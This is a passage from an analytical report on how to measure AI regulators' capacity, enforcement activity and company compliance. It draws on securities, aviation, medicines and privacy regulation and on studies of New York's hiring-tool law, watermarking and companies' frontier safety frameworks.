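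## Measuring what regulators can do and what they do

Whether a written rule improves safety depends partly on the regulator's capacity and how it uses that capacity to enforce the rule. Evidence of both can be found in records such as payrolls, budgets and case files, which researchers and international bodies have used to assess regulators of securities, aviation and medicines. Several of their methods would work for AI.

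### Staff and budgets compared with legal powers

In the 2000s, several economists concluded that public enforcement did little to help stock markets grow, and the World Bank repeated this in its advice to governments. The economists had measured enforcement by the regulator's formal powers, such as its independence, right to investigate and available criminal penalties. *Public and private enforcement of securities laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) instead tested measures of resources, using each securities regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget per billion dollars of GDP.

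Measures of formal powers and measures of resources often gave different results. France scored well above average on one index of formal powers, but its regulator's budget was about $29,000 per billion dollars of GDP, roughly a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 securities staff per million people, and Spain had just over eight. The two leading indices of formal powers had a correlation of only −0.11 with each other.

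Jackson and Roe then compared both measures with the total value of each country's listed companies, its trading volume, its number of domestic listed firms and its number of new listings. Staff or budget had a statistically significant link with these outcomes, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance, in 14 of 16 tests, compared with 3 of 12 for the index of formal powers. The link with staffing remained significant in 19 of 20 further tests that included factors such as disclosure rules, investors' rights to sue and the efficiency of the courts.

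Jackson and Roe's findings are good evidence that resources are a better sign of serious enforcement than legal powers. They are weaker evidence that hiring regulators makes markets grow, because causation probably runs both ways. Voters who own shares demand protection, and large markets need more supervision. Jackson and Roe accept this, and they note that the links weakened when they limited the influence of extreme cases. Their outcome measure, market size, is also only an indirect indicator of how much fraud investors suffer.

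Money and staff are inputs that a regulator can waste. Jackson and Roe mention agencies that hire cronies, and lean agencies that choose their cases well and punish severely. The US and British regulators had similar resources, but the Americans imposed far more formal sanctions, while the British put more effort into other kinds of supervision.

### How aviation auditors score a government

Auditors can check whether a regulator's staff do their jobs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, has audited how governments supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the results up to the end of 2024. Auditors worked through a standard list of 790 questions and marked each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not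 applicable. The score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Auditors mark a question as not satisfactory if they cannot find enough evidence that the state complies, so the government carries the burden of proof. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of supervision. The table gives the average score for each element across 159 states.

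| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authorities with functions and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
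| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The overall average rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. Scores in the first five rows, which describe what a government has set up, rose by 9.6 points on average, while scores in the last three, which describe what it does with companies, rose by 3.7. ICAO calculates a separate "implementation" score from the last three rows, which is sensible because the total can hide a large gap between the two groups. In Western and Central Africa, states averaged 83% for legislation and 36% for resolving safety problems.

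The scores have weaknesses that an AI audit would share. ICAO can verify a new law or procedure from documents without visiting the country, so marks for these are the easiest to raise. Governments can also ask for a visit, and they have more reason to ask when they have just fixed their problems. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO sees a general tendency to improve, but changes that large also mean that a single audit goes out of date quickly or that audit teams judge differently.

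The evidence that these scores predict safety is limited. ICAO points out that fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, and that there have been far fewer than there would have been at the best accident rate of 1975 to 1999. But the audits began after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. A comparison between countries would be a better test. An earlier ICAO report, with data up to 2010, stated that effective implementation correlated with accident rates, according to a summary by the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of that correlation probably comes from wealth, because rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better-trained crews as well as better regulators.

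### Maturity levels for medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which covers functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories, overseeing clinical trials and monitoring side effects. Assessors place each function at one of four maturity levels. At level 1 a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 its system performs only part of the essential work. Level 3 means the system is stable and works well, and level 4 means it is advanced and keeps improving. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, and in 2022 Singapore became the first country to reach level 4.

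Under the WHO rule, a country reaches level 3 overall only if all the relevant functions reach it. The ICAO percentage is an average, so excellent legislation can make up for poor surveillance. Suppose an AI regulator has full marks for legal powers, funding and complaint handling, but nobody on its staff can test a model. An average of the four would be 75%, while the WHO rule would rate the regulator at the level of its weakest function. The WHO rule suits AI better because each function depends on the others, since a power to evaluate models is useless without evaluators. However, one harsh judgment can decide the overall level and hide progress elsewhere, so assessors should also publish the level for each function.

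### What AI regulators have to work with

No international body audits AI regulators in this way, so an evaluator has to assemble the figures, and even staff numbers are uncertain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Three days later, the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These could be two counts of roughly the same team, or one count of existing staff and another of recruits. The AI Office as a whole, which also promotes research and the use of AI, reported more than 125 staff in 2025. An index could therefore cite sources for a headcount of 36, 38, 74 (the sum of the two) or more than 125.

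The choice of denominator matters as much. Thirty-six people for about 450 million inhabitants is 0.08 per million, a hundredth of the ratio Jackson and Roe found for Spain's securities regulator. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, because the unit supervises a few large developers rather than thousands of listed companies and brokers. If ten developers had models with systemic risk, the unit would have 3.6 people for each. Staff per supervised company is the better measure for duties on developers, and staff per thousand companies is better for duties on employers or banks.

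Critics consider the team too small. Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to increase it from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The target of 160 is a campaign demand. A better target would be based on how many models the office must examine each year and how many weeks a team needs for each.

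The AI Office has strong legal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and McNeil adds that it may interview a company's staff during an investigation. Mätzler notes that it has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Anyone assessing the office should record separately whether it has ever used each power, because a legal right to evaluate models doesn't show that it has completed an evaluation.

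National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Article 70 requires every member state to give its authorities adequate money, technology and staff, with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Each state must also report to the Commission on these resources and whether they are adequate, first by August 2025 and then every two years. These reports are a useful source of data, but the states assess themselves, and a finance ministry has little reason to admit that it has underfunded a regulator. Many states also missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities.

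Differences in national structure make staffing figures hard to compare. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, while Ireland gave the task to 15 existing bodies, including its data protection, financial and medicines regulators. If Ireland counted every employee of those bodies, it would appear to have one of Europe's largest AI inspectorates. Comparable reports would convert the hours staff spend on AI supervision into full-time posts and break these down by skill, such as engineering, law and administration.

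Outside the EU, most specialised bodies are testing institutes, and their published resources date from different years.

| Jurisdiction | Main specialised body | Resources or setting | Access to models | Powers after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as of 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers | None of its own; it can publish findings and advise ministers |
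| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 | Voluntary agreements, the first in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic | None of its own |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute | Mostly through cooperation | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
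| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Opened in February 2024 inside a government IT agency; the government later set a target of about 200 staff | Voluntary cooperation | None of its own; ministries can request information and publish it |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Part of Nanyang Technological University since 2024 | Research and voluntary testing | None of its own |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China, which is a regulator | Works with local offices; 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024 | Companies submit a safety assessment before offering many public services | Can withhold registration and have services suspended |

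A ranking by budget would put the British institute well ahead of the American one, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. China's regulator can, but it assesses models for forbidden political content as well as safety, so its high level of control partly reflects censorship. China also has a network of research institutions, launched in 2025, that represents it in international discussions of AI safety but has no regulatory powers.

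Among the twenty AI middle powers that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings. Such bodies can still be useful, because companies may be more open with an institute that cannot fine them, and a published result may lead them to fix a fault. But access depends on the companies' goodwill, so anyone assessing an institute should ask how many of the requested models it received, how long before release, and whether its testers could switch off the safeguards. Even an institute with a large budget may find very little if it gets access late.

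### Why a count of fines is ambiguous

Jackson and Roe considered measuring enforcement by counting sanctions but decided against it, because many countries did not publish the data, and regulators in Britain and Japan relied on private discussion and guidance where American ones brought formal cases. They also pointed out that a regulator could have a low count because it was so well equipped that nobody dared to break its rules.

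The number of fines depends on several quantities at once:

Fines = companies × share breaking the rule × share inspected × share of inspected breaches that inspectors detect

In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 1,000 companies, and the regulator inspects companies at random and fines every breach it detects.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies breaking the rule | 200 | 100 | 300 |
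| Companies inspected | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Rule-breakers among those inspected | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Share of these that inspectors detect | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Fines | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Compliance is best in year 2, when the regulator has more and better-trained inspectors and issues the most fines. It is worst in year 3, when budget cuts have taken effect and the regulator issues the fewest. Using fines to measure misconduct would therefore rank the years in reverse order. Dividing fines by inspections helps a little, giving 10% in year 1, 7.5% in year 2 and 10% in year 3, but it makes years 1 and 3 look the same even though 50% more companies broke the rule in year 3.

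Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, studied the budget and enforcement actions of the US Securities and Exchange Commission from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. They found that budget increases improved companies' compliance and also raised the number of enforcement actions. Enforcement actions rose even as compliance improved because the regulator was looking harder.

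### Estimating the violations that inspectors miss

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to separate violations from detection in a 1989 article, "The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants". Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission visited the plants and recorded breaches of safety rules. When an inspector recorded none, either the plant had complied or the inspector had missed a breach. Feinstein's method, called detection-controlled estimation, uses one equation for whether a violation occurred and another for whether the inspector detected it.

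V is the probability that a plant is breaking a rule, and it depends on the plant, for example on its age, design and operator. D is the probability that an inspector who visits a plant in breach detects the problem, and it depends on the inspector and the inspection. Then:

Probability of a recorded violation = V × D

Probability of no recorded violation = 1 − V × D

The researcher chooses whichever values for the plant and inspector characteristics make the observed records most likely. This works mainly because different inspectors visit similar plants. Suppose inspector A records a violation on 30% of visits and inspector B on 15%. If the commission did not send A to worse plants, V is the same for both, so B must detect half as many breaches as A. Feinstein found that detection rates differed considerably between inspectors.

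The comparison gives only a minimum for the true violation rate. If A detects everything, 30% of plants are in breach. If A misses a quarter of all breaches, the true rate is 30% ÷ 0.75 = 40%, and B detects only 37.5% of breaches. The records from A and B fit both cases equally well. To choose between them, the researcher has to assume either a mathematical form for V and D or that the best inspector misses nothing. The method also fails if managers send their best inspectors to the most troubled plants, because the researcher would then attribute those plants' higher violation rates to the inspectors' skill.

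An AI regulator could collect better data than Feinstein had by assigning inspectors at random and sending a second team to re-examine some of the same companies. State auditors did a similar check on New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools and found many more possible breaches than the city had. Random assignment would suit rules that cover thousands of employers or banks, but it would not work for the few developers of the most powerful models. For them, an outside team could repeat a sample of the regulator's evaluations and report which faults the regulator had missed.

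### One privacy law, many enforcers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, shows how much enforcement can vary under the same rules. It has applied since May 2018, and national authorities enforce it. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU office leads the case. Ireland therefore supervises Meta, Google and TikTok, which have their European headquarters there.

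Countries rank differently depending on the indicator. Spain's data protection authority has issued more fines than any other, most of them small. Ireland's has issued far fewer, but they include the largest under the GDPR, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023. Budgets also vary widely. Ireland increased its authority's funding from under €12 million in 2018 to about €26 million in 2023, while the authorities of the smallest member states had less than €1 million a year in the early 2020s.

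The share of cases that end in a fine is not comparable across countries either. The privacy group noyb, which files many complaints itself, calculated from official figures that an average of 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. The share was nearly 7% in Slovakia and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Some of the difference is real, but authorities also count cases differently. An authority that opens a case for every letter and data breach notice will seem much more lenient than one that resolves minor complaints by telephone before opening a case.

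The Irish totals also reflect pressure from other countries. The authority began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, ordered a reassessment. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In the Meta case, the Irish authority proposed no fine until the Board required one, so an index that credited Ireland with the full €1.2 billion would measure the Board's decisions as much as the Irish regulator's. Companies have also appealed many of the largest fines, so the state may wait years to collect them or never collect them.

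The WhatsApp case took 33 months, and others have taken longer. The EU responded in 2025 with a regulation that sets deadlines, generally 12 to 15 months, for cross-border investigations. Delay matters more for AI, where a developer may have replaced a model several times before a regulator rules on it.

### AI enforcement up to December 2026

Regulators have brought most of their AI cases under older, general laws. The table lists examples of different kinds of action and is not a complete record.

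| Date | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Dutch data protection authority | Fine of €30.5 million on Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company | GDPR |
| September 2024 | Texas attorney general | Settlement with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for hospital software; no fine | Consumer protection law |
| December 2024 | Italian data protection authority | Fine of €15 million on OpenAI over ChatGPT; OpenAI appealed | GDPR |
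| January 2025 | Italian data protection authority | Order stopping the Chinese developer DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | GDPR |
| April to June 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign | Rules on online content and AI services |
| July 2025 | Massachusetts attorney general | Settlement of $2.5 million with the student lender Earnest, partly over its automated lending decisions | Consumer protection and fair lending laws |
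| January 2026 | European Commission | Formal investigation into the platform X over its chatbot Grok | Digital Services Act |
| August 2026 onwards | EU AI Office | Requests for information from developers of general-purpose models | AI Act |

A search for enforcement actions under AI laws alone would find the EU and Chinese actions and miss almost everything else. The United States would appear to have no enforcement, although state attorneys general have used consumer law to obtain money and changes in conduct. Settlements are also ambiguous, because a company can agree to pay without admitting a breach, and no court decides whether one occurred.

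The Chinese figure of 3,500 products is not comparable to a single European investigation. Removing an unregistered app may take an official an afternoon, while a case against a large developer takes months. The campaign total is also weak evidence of how common violations were, because the regulator chose its own targets and the total depends on how many products it examined. It is better evidence that the regulator can act quickly and on a large scale.

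The case of Clearview AI shows that large fines can have little effect. The Italian, Greek and French authorities had each fined the company €20 million by the end of 2022, and the Dutch fine brought the total to €90.5 million. The company has no office in the EU and says that EU law does not apply to it. The Dutch authority complained that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and began to consider holding its directors personally responsible. Measured by the value of fines imposed, the four authorities would be among the most active enforcers on AI, but they would score low on fines collected or practices changed.

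The AI Office has so far taken only early steps. In August it asked the most advanced developers how they protect models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

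Counting these requests as more than 30 "enforcement actions" would exaggerate them. If a company does not answer a simple request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that. Later steps include orders to take specific measures and, in extreme cases, the withdrawal or recall of a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Evaluators could record the highest step that each case has reached. By early December 2026, every publicly known case was still at the request stage.

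National authorities started enforcing parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A low number of national cases by December would therefore reflect how recently enforcement began more than how well the authorities perform.

### Indicators that say more than a total

**Time to decision** shows whether a regulator can act while its decision still matters. It is better measured by the share of all cases opened in a given year that the regulator decides within 12 months, with separate figures for large and small cases, than by the median length of closed cases, which leaves out cases still open. If a regulator opens ten cases, decides six easy ones within four months, and still has four large ones open three years later, the median is at most four months, but the share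 decided within 12 months is only 60%. A regulator can still score well on this measure by dropping difficult cases, or by rushing them and then losing on appeal, so evaluators should also record how many decisions survive in court.

Legal time limits are a poor substitute for this measure. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's draft procedure for AI cases has a five-year limit on fines, but any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a maximum of ten years. A longer limit stops companies from escaping a fine by delaying, but it would also let the AI Office take most of a decade over one case.

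**The share of cases begun by the regulator** indicates whether it looks for problems or waits for others to find them. AI Founders predicts that the small EU team will mostly respond to complaints, which would leave out harms that victims cannot see, such as an unfair score from a hiring system. The AI Office's copyright requests clearly count as its own because it began them by checking who had published a training data summary. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches could be classified either way because they followed the companies' public disclosures, so coders would need a rule for such cases. A high share can also be a bad sign, since a regulator will begin nearly all of its cases itself if nobody knows about its complaint form.

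**Repeat violations** come closest to showing whether enforcement changes conduct, but only if the regulator reinspects the companies it sanctions. A regulator that never does would report zero repeats. Suppose a regulator sanctions 40 companies, reinspects 10 and finds 4 breaking the same rule again. Its repeat rate is 10% of all the companies it sanctioned, or 40% of those it reinspected. The 40% figure is a fair estimate if it chose the 10 at random, but too high if it chose companies it already suspected. For AI developers, the coding team must also decide in advance whether the same failure in a new model counts as a repeat. It should, because the duty to manage risk falls on the company, and otherwise a developer could start each release with a clean record.

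## Measuring how many companies comply

A regulator's files cover only the companies it has looked at, and it usually looks because someone complained or because it already had suspicions. Measuring compliance takes a sample chosen for that purpose, in four steps:

1. List the companies under the duty.
2. Draw a sample from the list at random.
3. Test each sampled company against the text of the rule and keep the evidence.
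4. Report the share that passed, with a range that reflects the size of the sample.

The first step is often the hardest for AI, because a company can use an AI system without telling any authority.

### Sampling employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women are selected, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination under the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum.

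For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had hired recent Cornell University graduates or were leading providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job advertisements for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined applicant might, and the researchers checked the students' findings. Eighteen employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both.

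The share with an audit is 18 ÷ 391, or 4.6%. The Wilson interval gives a range for it that works well even when the rate is close to zero:

Limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For 18 of 391, the limits are 2.9% and 7.2%. The simpler textbook formula fails on small samples. If none of 20 companies passed, it would give 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%.

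The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the list itself has two flaws. Employers of Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers found in a pilot search a month after the law took effect, when they already knew of 14 that had published audits. If all 14 were on the list, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, more than half of the 18. Among the other employers, the rate could be as low as 2%.

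Searches can also miss audit reports. When the researchers emailed the employers, they received two that the students had not found. A coder who read the law strictly might still count those two employers as noncompliant, because it requires employers to post the summary clearly and conspicuously.

### The missing denominator

The 4.6% is a share of all the sampled employers, and nobody knows how many of them the law covers. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies entirely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score.

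An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, which a search for published audits would not detect.

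The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers:

| Employers covered | Share of them with a published audit |
|---|---|
| 391 | 4.6% |
| 180 | 10% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 18 | 100% |

Even the last row is only a guess at the upper end, because the 18 may include employers that had no duty to comply. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

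A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not reveal this denominator. To find it, the city would have to ask a random sample of employers which tools they use and how they weigh the results, and penalize false answers. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the department's commissioner has a general subpoena power, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so the lack of that power may be less of an obstacle.

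A later search was wider but had the same problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often but not always includes automated screening. To their knowledge, the city keeps no public register of audits. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one, so researchers who want to measure change have to archive every page they find.

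Gerchick and colleagues also assessed the quality of the published audits. Many left out applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Suppose the example above had 40 more applicants of unrecorded sex, all of them women, and 10 went through. The women's selection rate would fall from 42% to 37%, and the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way. An employer can therefore meet the duty to publish with an audit that reveals little about bias.

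### What the city's reviewers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but when the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32, they found at least 17 potential problems.

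The department's results imply that 31 of the 32 companies complied, or 97%. The state auditors' results imply a rate of 47% or lower if each of the 17 problems was at a different company. The gap mostly measures how well the department detects breaches. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, it detected 1 in 17, or about 6%, with a Wilson interval from 1% to 27%. The auditors called these potential problems, and no court has ruled on them, but if only eight were real, including the one the department found, it would still have detected only one in eight.

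Neither review covered employers that had published nothing, so neither can correct the 4.6% estimate. Complaints would not improve it much, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The department's staff had also not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and see demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale reports that by November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research division. If it records more violations in 2027, better detection may be the reason.

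### Testing products for labels

Researchers can check compliance with some duties by testing the product itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and requires a visible disclosure on deepfakes. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators: 40 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten popular models and apps from Hugging Face. They asked each system for a harmless picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation, looked for marks in the images and ran the available detection tools.

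Nineteen systems (38%) had some machine-readable marking. Five of those marked only some of their images, so a stricter test would count 14 systems (28%). Nine systems (18%) added a visible label, but five of them let users remove it by ticking a box or paying, leaving four systems (8%) that did not offer this. The most common machine-readable mark was metadata, a text record inside the image file that is easy to delete. The Act requires marking to be robust as far as is technically feasible, so some of the 19 systems might fail a legal test.

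The sample was not random, and it gives a small app the same weight as ChatGPT. Eight of the ten developers that ran their own models marked their images, so the share of AI images with a mark could be much higher than 38%. The detection tools could also miss some marked systems, since a system with a secret watermark that its documentation does not mention would look unmarked.

Rijsbosch and colleagues did not call any of this non-compliance, because the duty was not due to apply until August 2026. They published their detection tool, so another team could run the same test on the same systems now and measure the change from their figures. The same method would suit China's labelling rules. Researchers could sample from the Chinese regulator's register of generative AI services, which would avoid New York's problem of not knowing who the law covers.

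### Checking companies against their own promises

Companies wrote or agreed to many of the standards for the most advanced models. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

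A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that secrecy about security can be sensible. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, but publishing details of those protections could help a thief. The paper gives the average score for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because with eleven zeros and a top score of two out of three, the average can't exceed 21%.

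Questions that do not apply to a company can also inflate its score. The average score for labelling audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies received full marks. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 84%. The usual remedy is to exclude a company from the average for any duty that does not apply to it.

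The two raters agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. If each awarded points at about the final average rate, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.5. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement, because a promise to "advance privacy" gives a rater little to test. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' conduct.

Developers of the most advanced models have since published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office such a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines for breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria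 adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These scores rate what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. They also note that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which a company can hardly violate. A compliance rate under SB 53 would therefore favour developers with vague frameworks over those with precise ones, unless evaluators published it alongside a score for each framework's content.

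Companies also change their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not clearly disclose 64% of the changes that altered what they had to do (Wilson interval 59% to 69%). Counting partial mentions as disclosure reduces the figure to 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies did not clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

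Most of this would not be a breach. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days, and the Code requires signatories to send updates to the AI Office, but neither requires a list of every change. One weakness of the coding is that an AI system from the Claude family, made by one of the companies under study, did the first pass. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, and no second person coded independently. Still, the result matters because anyone measuring compliance must judge each act against the version in force on that day, and Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with different text at the same address or under the same version label.

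Outsiders have made few attempts to check whether companies keep to these frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to how new the frameworks are, the shortage of public information and the lack of standardised external audits. The AI Office has written to more than 30 companies about copyright, but outsiders could not calculate a compliance rate from those letters unless the office also published how many companies must provide a summary of their training data.

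### Inferring compliance from incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, selected from the 1,365 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It uses automated keyword searches of the reports to score each incident against nine provisions of the AI Act, the EU's privacy law and a voluntary US risk framework. Its main finding is that 77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring after release that Article 72 of the AI Act requires.

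That figure is not a compliance rate, for several reasons. The first is selection. A database of failures leaves out every system that worked, and it will rarely include faults that a company found and fixed before anyone noticed. Take an invented population of 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 have proper monitoring:

| | Systems | Share with a public incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 800 | 1% | 8 |
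| Not monitored | 200 | 13.5% | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.5% | 35 |

Here 80% of systems comply, yet 27 of the 35 incidents (77%) involve systems without monitoring. The more incidents monitoring prevents, the more the incident record understates compliance.

The evidence is also limited. A newspaper report about a faulty chatbot is unlikely to mention the developer's monitoring, so a keyword search can find no sign of monitoring even when the developer did plenty. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect a gap in reporting. For the privacy law, they put 92% of the relevant incidents in a category for insufficient evidence, but for the AI Act they counted incidents with no sign of monitoring as non-compliant. They recommend that experts check the automated coding in future work.

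The largest error is legal, because Article 72 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the Act's duties for those systems have not started yet. The Act did not exist when the earliest of these incidents happened. Scoring old events against a new law can give a useful baseline, as Rijsbosch and colleagues showed, but a company cannot fail to comply with a duty it did not have. Companies also cannot violate the US framework, because it is voluntary.

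Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of cases where the company's own monitoring detected the problem, against 5.3% where outsiders found it. Part of this gap results from their method, because they counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and Mumtaz and colleagues caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Their finding that outsiders, including journalists, users and researchers, discovered 95% of the incidents in the sample is more solid, but that share is probably too high for failures in general, since the database misses many that companies resolve privately.

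### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When outsiders cannot test a company themselves, they often have to rely on its own account. Zhu notes, for example, that Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. Audits are supposed to solve this problem, but under Local Law 144 and many other rules, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

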